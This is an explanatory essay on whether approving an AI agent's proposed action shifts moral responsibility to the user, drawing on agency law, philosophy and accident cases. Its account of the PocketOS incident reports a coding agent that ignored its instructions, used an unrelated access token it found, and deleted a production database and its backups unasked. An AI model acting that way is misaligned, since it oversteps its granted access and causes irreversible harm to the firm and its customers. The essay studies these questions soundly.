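# Does approving an AI agent's action make the user morally responsible for it?

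## What an approval step is and why it might shift responsibility

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on other systems, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents pause before some of these actions, show the user what they are about to do, and go ahead only if the user agrees. This pause is called an approval step, or a confirmation in some products, and the person who answers it is the approver. Approval steps exist mainly for safety, since a person may catch a mistake before it does damage. But if an approved action does harm anyway, someone can point to the approval and say that the user chose the action. It is far from obvious how much moral weight that approval carries.

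The argument that an approval step matters a great deal starts from an ordinary view about helping. A locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class seems less culpable for a burglary committed by a pupil than a locksmith who breaks into the house himself, because the pupil could have chosen not to commit it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses this example. It treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that come about through a third party's free actions, though it allows that both locksmiths may have acted wrongly. The law has a related doctrine of intervening choice.

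A chatbot that only answers questions is in the teacher's position, because someone else decides whether to act on what it says. When an agent acts on its own, its output is itself the deletion, payment or sent email, so no one makes that decision before the harm occurs. An approval step seems to restore the decision by letting the user choose whether the action happens, and the agent again seems only to have made a suggestion.

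Whether it really is back in that position is less clear, and a second distinction in Anthropic's document shows why. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does uninstructed than for what a user explicitly requests, much as a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does it on the client's orders. An approved action fits neither description well, because the agent proposed it and the user then agreed to it. Much of the dispute is about whether that agreement turns the proposal into an instruction.

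### The deleted volume

Suppose a car-rental firm uses an agent to tidy its cloud account, the rented storage and computing that its software runs on. The agent looks for things the firm pays for but no longer uses. It stops and asks the user, an employee of the firm, "Delete volume 7?" (a volume is a block of cloud storage that works like a disk drive). The user clicks yes. Volume 7 held the customers' bookings, and when customers arrive the next morning to collect their cars, the firm has no record of their bookings.

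The case follows the PocketOS incident of April 2026, with one large change. In the real incident, the agent deleted a production volume holding a live business's data without asking anybody.

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, on Friday 24 April. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, and it used the token to send one delete request to the cloud provider, Railway. Within nine seconds, the request had erased the database and the backups that Railway kept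 in the same volume. On Saturday, the rental companies had customers at their counters but no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours.

Railway recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained from the provider's side that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The change also matters morally, because approving an action that can be undone for two days is a much less serious decision than approving one that is final.

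The agent ran a destructive command even though its written instructions forbade it. An approval step in the full sense does not depend on the model's obedience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the surrounding program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. Crane's first demand after the incident was for a barrier of this kind, a confirmation that no agent could complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name. If Railway had offered one and Crane had typed the name, the bookings would still have been lost, but Crane would have had to account for approving the deletion when complaining about Cursor and Railway.

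### Forms of approval

The simplest form of approval is one question about one action, such as "Delete volume 7?" It is also the usual kind. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while they run, most of them command by command. The drawback is the number of prompts. A single request to rework a program's login system can set off dozens, one for each file written or command run. The other forms of approval are largely ways of asking less often.

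One way to seek approval is to show the user a plan. Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and later to approve the finished code. In the rental firm's case, the plan might contain the line "remove unused storage", and the user could read the whole plan without seeing any mention of volume 7. Approving a plan can also determine how closely the user supervises the work that follows. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a documentation page for Claude Code, says the user's options when a plan is ready include approving it and letting the agent proceed without routine prompts, or approving it but still reviewing each edit before it is made.

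Agents that change files often show a diff, a display of the lines that the change would remove and add. If the firm listed its storage in a configuration file, the user would see the entry for volume 7 marked for removal, perhaps with a label that showed what it contained. No approval step shows much more than this. But one Claude Code mode accepts edits within the working folder, including deletions, as they happen, so the user reviews them only afterwards, when it is too late to permit or refuse them.

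Many products also let users give standing approval, by offering "always allow" or "don't ask again" alongside yes and no. Wang and colleagues found this to be the most common set of options. Each standing approval lets the agent do more without asking, and only two of the products they studied had any way to narrow that permission again. Suppose that volumes 3, 4 and 5 held old test data and that the user, tired of the questions, chose "always allow" at the third prompt. The agent then deletes volume 7 without asking. The firm can still show that the user said yes, but the user did so before volume 7 had come up.

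Some products let the user switch the prompts off altogether. Nobody approves any particular action in that case, though somebody did choose the setting.

The newest arrangement replaces the person with an automatic check. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But in Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model now reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request, reach unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for most subscribers in August 2026, citing tests in which the check caught more dangerous commands than human approvers did. Users can still write rules that force a prompt, and Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode in place of review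 for sensitive operations. With an agent like this, many actions go ahead without human approval, so the question of whether approval shifts responsibility arises only for those that a rule or the software still sends to a person.

Forms of approval differ in how much information they give the user, as well as in how often they occur. According to Wang and colleagues, some prompts show little more than "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess what they are approving. Others show the raw command, which helps only people who can read it. Diffs and plans are far more informative, but users see them less often than prompts to approve a single command, which are the least informative.

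Approval steps also differ in what the approver was doing beforehand. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the fourth level, the agent makes its own plan and turns to the approver only when it is stuck or needs a password or sign-off on something consequential. At the fifth, the observer's only control is an off-switch. An operator, at the first level, also approves suggestions, but is running the work and knows what each suggestion is for. An approver may have spent the past hour on something else. The paper leaves open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" in the approver role, and how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. In its framework, a developer chooses the level and could give a very capable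 agent a low one. If so, the approver's limited view of the work is partly the result of the developer's decision.

### Responsibility, blame and liability

Moral responsibility, blameworthiness and liability for the lost bookings are different things that are easy to confuse. A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome if their relation to it makes them a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Blameworthiness is narrower, because it also requires that what the person did was wrong and that they have no adequate excuse. If the user had known what was on volume 7 and deleted it to stop thieves who were copying customers' card details from it, the user would be responsible for the lost bookings but perhaps not blameworthy. Liability is a duty, under law or a contract, to bear a loss or a penalty. The rental firm may owe its customers refunds even if nobody there did anything wrong.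 Parties can also transfer liability through a contract or insurance, but nobody can get rid of blame that way. So a clause that makes the user liable for every approved action does not settle whether the user deserves blame for any of them.

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility, and both go back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance make an act involuntary. The control condition requires that what happened was up to the person, who could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew what they were doing and what might result, or at least should have known, because ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who could easily have checked.

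The user seems to meet the control condition, since refusing would have saved the bookings, but that control was limited to vetoing one proposal that the user had not framed. It is less clear that the user meets the knowledge condition. "Delete volume 7?" identifies the volume but not its contents, and whether the user should have checked depends on how easy checking was and how much the firm's other arrangements encouraged it. It also matters who supplied the information. Anthropic holds that a user who gets Claude's help by giving it false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm. At an approval step, the agent gives information to the user, so if the prompt had read "Delete unused volume 7?", the user would have been the one acting on false context.

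If approval shifts responsibility to the user, it must shift it from someone else. In the lockpicking class, the teacher and the burglar are both people who can be responsible. Philosophers dispute whether software can be morally responsible for anything. If it cannot, any responsibility that approval shifts must come from the people behind the agent. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer offers it to users or puts it to work in an organisation. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a consultant's commentary on the PocketOS case, divides the decisions similarly: developers decide whether the system asks for confirmation, deployers provide the credentials and set the limits, and users make the immediate request. In real cases, these roles can be split or combined. At PocketOS, one company had built the model and another the agent, a third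 ran the cloud service that accepted the request, and PocketOS itself was both deployer and user. In the invented case, the rental firm is the deployer and its employee is the user.

The customers at the counter are third parties who never saw the prompt and agreed to nothing. If the employee had lost only their own files, one could say that they had accepted a risk to themselves, and Anthropic counts that kind of consent among the things that make a harm less serious. But the employee cannot consent for the customers, so the employee's approval can at most affect who is answerable to them.

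### Four answers

One view is that approval makes the deletion the user's own act, just as someone who authorises another person to sign a contract is bound by the signature. A second is that approval steps mostly shift blame onto a person who had little control and shield the companies that did have it. A third is that the user becomes responsible alongside the developer and the deployer, whose responsibility is not reduced. The last is that approval counts only if the user understood what they were approving and was free to refuse.

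## The view that approving makes the action the user's own

People who think that approval makes an action the user's own compare the user to a homeowner who tells a solicitor to accept an offer. The homeowner cannot complain afterwards that the solicitor sold the house. On this view, the user has deleted volume 7 just as the homeowner has sold the house, because the AI agent that sent the delete request was acting for the user and with the user's permission. The main argument for this view is about authorisation. Three others, about the user's veto, the user's knowledge and the respect owed to an adult's decisions, support it.

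### Authorising what someone else does

The philosopher David Atenasio argues that an agreement can make one person deserve blame for what another person freely does, and not only for having helped. In such an agreement, one person authorises the other, which means signalling that you are willing to have someone do a certain thing on your behalf. If Clytemnestra hires Aegisthus to kill her husband, she is to blame for the killing itself, along with Aegisthus, but she would not be if Aegisthus had decided on it alone. Atenasio thinks a shared aim is not enough, because then a baker who supplied bread to bomber crews to help them burn a city would be as guilty of mass murder as the crews.

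Clicking yes below "Delete volume 7?" easily fits this definition, and adding a disclaimer would not change that. Atenasio imagines a husband who leaves a pile of money on a hitman's kitchen table, says it would be great if his wife were dead, and adds that he is not asking for anything. The husband has still authorised the murder. Likewise, a user who clicks yes while insisting that the decision is the agent's has authorised the deletion.

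Wiland, in *Moral advice and joint agency*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If Homer orders Barney to rob Moe's bar and Barney does it, most systems of criminal law count both as robbers, and Homer can face as severe a punishment as Barney. The order alone does not make Homer a robber, because he would not be one if Barney had ignored it. Wiland argues that Homer is a robber because the two robbed the bar together. Wiland's chapter "(En)joining Others", which Story discusses in *Review of Oxford Studies in Agency and Responsibility, Volume 6*, gives a more innocent example. Two people are rescuing someone from a burning house when one smells gas and tells the other to shut the valve. The person who gave the instruction knows why the other is turning the valve without having to watch or work it out, which is how people normally know what they themselves are doing. The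 employee at the rental firm knows in much the same way why volume 7 is being removed, since they and the agent are tidying the account together.

It is odd, though, to speak of doing something together with a program. Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, thinks that responsibility for a directed action does not require joint activity. Suppose you see police mistreating someone on an empty street, and you send passing drivers down it so that the mistreatment will stop. You and the drivers are not doing anything together, but you share responsibility for their being there because your intention guides where they go. Story also gives the example of a chief executive who knows that profits are falling and has a press officer announce that they are rising. The false announcement belongs to the executive as well as to the press officer, who is carrying out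 the executive's intention.

The view can also hold even if software has no intentions at all. In that case the agent is a tool, like the remote-controlled arm that Story describes for handling dangerous objects. When an operator picks something up with such an arm, the operator has picked it up. So the deletion seems to be the user's own action whether the agent is more like a press officer or more like a mechanical arm.

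All of these examples, however, differ from approving an agent's proposal. The executive, Homer and the operator of the arm each decided what was to happen before anyone or anything else did it. At an approval step, the agent picks out volume 7 and the user agrees. Story describes a person who follows a direction as taking up somebody else's intention and acting on it without deliberating afresh. This fits a user who clicks yes to get on with the day. If so, the user took up the agent's plan, rather than the agent taking up the user's. Wiland's account raises a further problem for the view, because Wiland also holds that an adviser whose bad advice someone trusts is often rightly blamed for what follows. If a person had made the proposal, that person would still be open to blame.

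A defender can answer that the user started the process by telling the agent to tidy the account, and that the approval prompt only settled a detail. That seems right for a volume of old test data. For volume 7, it depends on how much the original instruction covered, a question lawyers have spent far more time on than philosophers have.

The other difficulty is identifying which act the user authorised. Wiland borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe the point that one piece of behaviour has several descriptions, each giving the reason for the one before. A man moves his arm in order to turn a wheel, in order to divert a trolley, in order to save five lives. The employee approved the deletion of volume 7 in order to tidy the account. Destroying the bookings is not in that sequence, because nobody did anything in order to destroy them. Atenasio's theory is likewise about intentional wrongdoing, and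 it allows the excuse that a person was justifiably unaware of the consequences. Saba Bazargan-Forward's theory, which Blomberg (2024) examines in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, also leaves the lost bookings out. It can hold the person who decides accountable for the wrongful purpose of what another person carries out, but tidying an account is not a wrongful purpose. The authorisation argument therefore makes the deletion the user's own, but blaming the user for the lost bookings requires a further claim about what the user knew or ought to have found out.

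### Actual authority and ratification

The law of agency governs when one person, the principal, is bound by what another person, the agent, does for them. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) states that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense, even when it serves as a go-between. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) still finds the doctrine useful for working out who is liable when software exceeds its authority, but warns against treating the software as a person. The comparison below is therefore an analogy and could not be used in court as it stands.

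The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal and agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent has actual authority to take a step if, when taking it, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it done. This authority extends, within limits, beyond what the principal spelled out. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The request clearly lets the mechanic use a half-inch socket and clearly doesn't let the mechanic open a research laboratory to invent better brakes, but people might disagree about whether it covers ordering parts.

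The instruction "tidy the cloud account" works like "repair the brakes". It plausibly covers deleting three volumes of old test data, but plausibly not deleting the live bookings. Approval has its clearest effect here, because a user who approves the deletion of volume 7 specifically turns a doubtful case of implied authority into one of express authority. On this reading, the view that approval makes the action the user's own has a respectable basis in law.

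Even so, the definition depends on what the agent could reasonably believe. If a human assistant saw bookings for the next morning in volume 7, asked the employee only "Delete volume 7?" and got a yes, the assistant could hardly claim to believe that the employee wanted the bookings deleted.

Approval can also come after the fact, and the law then calls it ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes a definition in which a person affirms an act that someone else has already done, and the act takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, the principal is liable only if they made a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act with full knowledge of all the relevant events. Approval is not enough if it leaves unclear which conduct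 the principal is accepting.

Reviewing a coding agent's edits after it has made them closely resembles ratification. Under the jury instruction's standard, a user who skims forty changes and keeps them all has not ratified a change they didn't notice.

Approval comes before the action, so it is closer to actual authority than to ratification. That suits the view, because actual authority depends on what the principal appeared to want, not on how much the principal knew. But an approver is in one way more like a ratifier, because someone or something else has already worked out what to do and the approver only accepts or rejects the result. A principal who gives instructions in advance at least knows what they had in mind. It is hard to see why ratification's strict rule about knowledge should apply to a person who accepts a finished act but not at all to a person who accepts a finished plan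 a second before it runs.

### The veto, the knowledge and the respect

The simpler veto argument is that volume 7 would still exist if the user had not approved its deletion. Wiland says that an adviser who tips an undecided person into acting supplies a "necessary and critical element of the act", and the user has supplied at least that much. The user has also acted, rather than only failing to step in. This makes the argument stronger for approval steps than for supervision in which a person can interrupt the agent but a deletion goes ahead if they do nothing.

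But the deletion also required the developer to give the agent a way to delete storage, the rental firm to give it credentials that worked on live data, and the cloud provider to accept the request. Any of them could have made the deletion impossible. The user differs from them mainly in having come last. Atenasio distinguishes being to blame for another's act from being complicit in it, where a person answers only for their own contribution. By itself, the user's veto establishes at most complicity. With standing approval, for example, a click on "always allow" at volume 5 is just as necessary for the loss of volume 7 as a yes to volume 7 itself would be, but it gives the user no chance to refuse that deletion.

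A better reason to hold the user responsible is that the user knows things nobody at the developer could know. The company that built the agent has perhaps thousands of customers and doesn't know what any of them keeps on a volume called 7. The employee works at the rental firm, knows that it depends on its bookings, and can ask the colleague at the next desk what the volume holds.

Some engineers make much the same point. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, propose an operating system, so far only a design, in which an agent must declare what it intends to do before it starts and can then do nothing else. Human confirmation is a basic function of the system. It interrupts the agent before a high-risk action so that the user or someone responsible in the organisation can check the action against their real intent,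 their appetite for risk and the business context. The system also records who confirmed what, and under which version of the rules. Low-risk actions that someone can undo may run without confirmation. The researchers call for a "responsibility anchor", an identifiable person who authorised the step, and they say that no system can hand final responsibility for signing a contract, moving money or changing a live service to an automated executor.

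That last claim is plausible, but even if responsibility has to rest with people, the user is only one of the people who could bear it. The record establishes that a particular person approved a particular action at a particular time, but not what that person understood. The trustworthiness of human approvals is one of the design's listed assumptions, along with working encryption, so the design offers no evidence that approvals are trustworthy.

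Zhao and colleagues also describe an attack that shows how a person could approve every step without approving the outcome. An agent fetches some data, has a model summarise it, writes the summary to a document and uploads the document. Each step is legitimate, but together they can leak confidential information outside the company. They propose that the system look for such chains and refer the risky ones to a person. If the system misses one, a user could have a record of approving all four steps without knowing about the leak.

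A more general weakness of the knowledge argument is that the relevant knowledge is usually split between the user and the agent. Kolt (2026) applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI agents, and counts information asymmetry, discretion and loyalty among the main problems they raise. The employee knows what the bookings are worth to the firm, but the agent, which has just gone through the account, may be the only one that has looked at where they are stored. The prompt "Delete volume 7?" doesn't mention the bookings, so the employee can't weigh their worth without remembering or finding out what is on the volume. Being well placed to know something is a reason to expect a person to check, so it can support blaming them for not checking. How much checking a prompt should require of the user, and how much it should do for them, is a question for the view that only informed and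 free approval counts.

Another argument is based on respect for users. Adults sign leases, agree to operations and lend money to relatives, and others hold them to those decisions when things go badly. To say that a user's approval counts for nothing, because users are hurried or do not read, is to treat them as people who cannot make decisions. Users who want the final say over what their agents do should also expect to answer for it, and it would be strange to say that a decision was never really theirs whenever it turns out badly.

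This is a good argument against ignoring approvals, but a poor one for treating them as settling who is responsible. A person who says "I agreed, but you told me the volume was unused" is asking others to take their decision seriously, including the information they based it on, and not asking for special protection. Nor is it paternalistic to hold the user responsible for approving while also holding the developer responsible for how its agent put the question. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, so the argument is strongest where the user is the one who stands to lose.

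### Whose loss it is

Suppose volume 7 held only the employee's own photographs, which the firm had let them store there. The employee clicks yes, and the agent deletes the photographs. The view is most convincing in this case, because the employee authorised the deletion and could have refused it, nobody else was likely to know that the photographs mattered, and by agreeing without checking, the employee waived any complaint about having forgotten what was there. If the employee demanded compensation from the developer, the developer could reasonably reply, "but you said yes".

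A waiver would not answer every complaint, because it covers only the risks that the person took on. If the prompt had called the volume unused when the agent had seen that somebody opened the files that week, the employee would have accepted the risk of misremembering, but not the risk of being given a false description. The employee could still complain about the false description after approving the action.

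If the customers' bookings are back on the volume, the employee sees the same prompt, makes the same click and authorises the deletion exactly as much as before. But the customers waived nothing, and the employee's permission to manage the firm's storage doesn't extend to giving up their claims. A family left without a car has whatever complaint it had before against anyone whose conduct helped to cause the loss, and the employee's approval doesn't answer that complaint.

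In the bookings case, respect for the user's choice is almost irrelevant, since nobody is protecting the user from anything. The knowledge argument is stronger, because the employee knew that strangers were relying on the firm's data and so had more reason to look before agreeing. The employee may well deserve more blame when the bookings are lost than when the photographs are, yet the approval does less to excuse anybody else.

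Agency law supports the same conclusion. Kleinberger notes that third parties figure prominently in it because principals mostly use agents to deal with the rest of the world. Binding a principal to what an agent did gives outsiders someone to hold to the deal, so using the rule to leave the customers with fewer people to complain to would reverse its purpose. The employee who approved the deletion is also a human agent of the rental firm, and if giving that approval was part of the employee's job, it legally counts as the firm's. Read strictly, the doctrine makes the deletion the firm's own.

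None of this settles whether anyone else's share of responsibility gets smaller. The theories of authorisation make a further person responsible, but the person who acted remains responsible too. Barney is a robber whether or not Homer ordered the robbery, and Aegisthus is a murderer either way. According to Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, a person can also be responsible for an act without having authorised it, so the developer could be responsible for the deletion even though it never approved it.

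Owens argues in *What is the Problem with Authority* that when a subordinate obeys a binding command, responsibility for complying passes from the subordinate to the superior. If the user's approval were such a command, it would relieve whoever obeyed it of responsibility. But the agent that obeyed is a program, which may have had no responsibility to lose. The developer obeyed no command from the employee. It may be responsible for how it built the agent and what it made the prompt show, and it had done both before the employee was asked anything.

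## The view that approval steps push blame onto people without control

Critics of approval steps argue that other people have already made decisions that limit the user's control. By the time the employee sees "Delete volume 7?", the developer has chosen what the prompt shows, the cloud provider has determined whether a deletion can be undone, and the rental firm has decided how much other work the employee must do that morning. Yet if the bookings disappear, the employee is the easiest person to blame because they clicked yes. On this view, approval steps often do little to prevent bad deletions but strongly influence who is blamed for them.

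*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives this pattern its usual name. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over what it did. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver, but here the person nearest to the system takes the impact, and the system keeps its good reputation. Elish thinks this can happen by accident as well as on purpose.

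Elish, an anthropologist by training, mostly describes how newspapers and official inquiries assign blame. To show that the blame is misplaced, she must also show that the operators had less control than people assumed, which depends on the details of the accidents she discusses.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that draws heat from the reactor's own cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed and backup pumps started, but a valve that someone had left closed after a routine test two days earlier blocked their water. A relief valve that had opened to release pressure also jammed open, so the reactor's cooling water drained away. Nothing in the control room showed the relief valve's actual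 position.

The operators also had no direct reading of the amount of cooling water. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. With alarms going off, they concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on "human error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish replies that the operators made wrong decisions because they had wrong information. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and workers had cut corners on valve tests to save the managers time and money.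 Those were also human errors, but the phrase "human error" generally refers to mistakes by operators, not by designers or managers.

An employee who sees only a volume number is in a position much like the operators'. Their actions can turn a small problem into a large one, but they rely on a display that somebody else designed.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. The flight computer also stopped providing its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but one of the two junior pilots, probably in a panic, pulled it up.

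The controls made the mistake harder to correct. Only one pilot could be in control at a time, and neither could feel what the other was doing with his stick, so at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. Then the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct move, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

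French investigators named several causes, including the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news coverage in 2012 focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the human pilot the specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. An approval step can have the same effect. If the agent's job is to delete only after asking and getting a yes, then it did its job on volume 7, and the fault must lie with whoever said yes.

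Since Elish wrote about Flight 447, the Paris Court of Appeal has convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash. Its ruling of 21 May 2026 held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The court fined each company €225,000, the most it could impose, and both said they would appeal. A lower court had acquitted them in April 2023, finding acts of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the appeal judges called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" because the companies could have dealt sooner with the known icing problem and the inadequate pilot training.

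So blame first placed on an operator can later shift. But the correction took seventeen years and a criminal appeal, and few companies will face anything like that over a deleted database. The word "solely" is also hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings about the crew. Even if Elish is right that the early coverage blamed the pilots too much, they may still have deserved some of the blame.

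### The Uber safety driver

In the case closest to an approval step, a company had put a person in place specifically to catch its system's mistakes. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her or predicted that she would move into the car's path.

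The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had turned it off and relied on the driver instead. When Volvo later ran 20 simulations with the braking on, the car avoided the crash in 17 of them, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Having a person in the seat let Uber do without another safeguard, so the human check replaced a layer of safety instead of adding one.

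The first headlines were about Uber. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) recounts how they turned to Vasquez within days, after the release of a video that showed her glancing down just before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the car, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of an adequate way to deal with their complacency only as contributing factors.

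Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) quotes the prosecutor telling the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time. Vasquez was the only one convicted of a crime, though Uber also faced consequences. It withdrew its self-driving cars from Arizona, whose governor barred it from further testing, and, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*, reportedly settled with Herzberg's family.

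Whether that was unfair depends partly on what she was looking at, which is disputed. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. Marc Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the car had completed the same test route 72 times without trouble, which made some loss of vigilance inevitable. He says the NTSB acknowledged this but still named the driver as the cause. His argument is persuasive if her mind simply wandered, but less so if she was watching a show, because people don't start streaming one inadvertently, as they might start daydreaming.

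Approvers are in one way easier to blame than the people in all three cases, because they give an explicit yes that the software can record. Vasquez failed to act, and the pilots acted in confusion. Elish discusses an early example of approval from 2015, when Tesla proposed that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver had signed off by using the turn signal. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, warned the same year that drivers using its Autosteer feature could not abdicate responsibility. A driver can judge whether to approve a lane change by looking in the mirror, but the employee at the rental firm can judge the agent's action only if the prompt provides the necessary information.

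Elish also gives a case where the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and the facts emerged so slowly that investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before newspapers covered the story. With an approval step, the firm has a log entry naming the person who approved the action before any investigation begins.

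### Agency laundering

Elish explains who tends to get blamed, but not what anyone does wrong by letting that happen. Critics can find an account of that wrong in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, where Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that being responsible for something means others can rightly ask you to account for it by giving your reasons and intentions. They describe agency laundering as avoiding that request by putting a technology, a procedure or another person between yourself and the result.

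Their definition has five conditions. The launderer is morally responsible for some domain, and ensures that another process, person or entity plays a causal part in what happens there. The launderer also credits that other party, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures how far the launderer caused the result, so they fail to account adequately for something they are responsible for.

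Suppose the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but wants to avoid a fight with the people who teach it. She appoints a committee that she knows will vote to abolish it, and when the teachers complain, she says it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering even if the subject deserved to be abolished, because the teachers can no longer ask her for her real reasons. In their second case, the head also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but she appoints it because she believes the department should make such decisions together. They do not count this as laundering, because she only has to account for setting up the committee.

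Most of their real cases involve software. Starting in 2012, the Houston school district used scores from a private company's program to decide which teachers to dismiss as ineffective. The teachers could not check their scores, and the district told them that correcting a single error would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress, which is different from how much a particular teacher contributed to that progress. So the dismissed teachers got a faulty account of why they lost their jobs.

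In Houston, people shifted blame onto a program, whereas an approval step can let the people who made a program shift blame onto its user. The definition covers both cases, but the committee is a better comparison for the approval step, because the developer, like the head of department, arranges for somebody else to say yes. What matters is whether the developer can honestly say that the user made the decision.

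### When oversight becomes a reason to adopt a bad system

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, makes a related argument about governments. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms public agencies use. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he has since said that part of the problem is that overseers have many cases to review and little time.

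Ben Green thinks that requiring officials to check an algorithm's results also does harm, because it gives everyone a false sense of security. It lets an agency justify adopting an algorithm that would otherwise be too unreliable to defend. If the algorithm then hurts someone, attention goes to the front-line official and away from the agency leaders who chose it and the vendor that sold it. His examples include a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a facial-recognition match. The argument also fits the case of Uber's emergency brake, although no government policy was involved.

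He would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public would then review the agency's case. Policymakers have mostly not followed him. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government.

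The part about evidence carries over easily to coding agents, although none of those 41 policies is about one and a car-rental firm has no public to hold a review. A developer that presents approval as a safeguard should have some reason to believe that people in the approver's position catch the mistakes it is meant to prevent. The employee should not have to supply that evidence after the bookings are gone.

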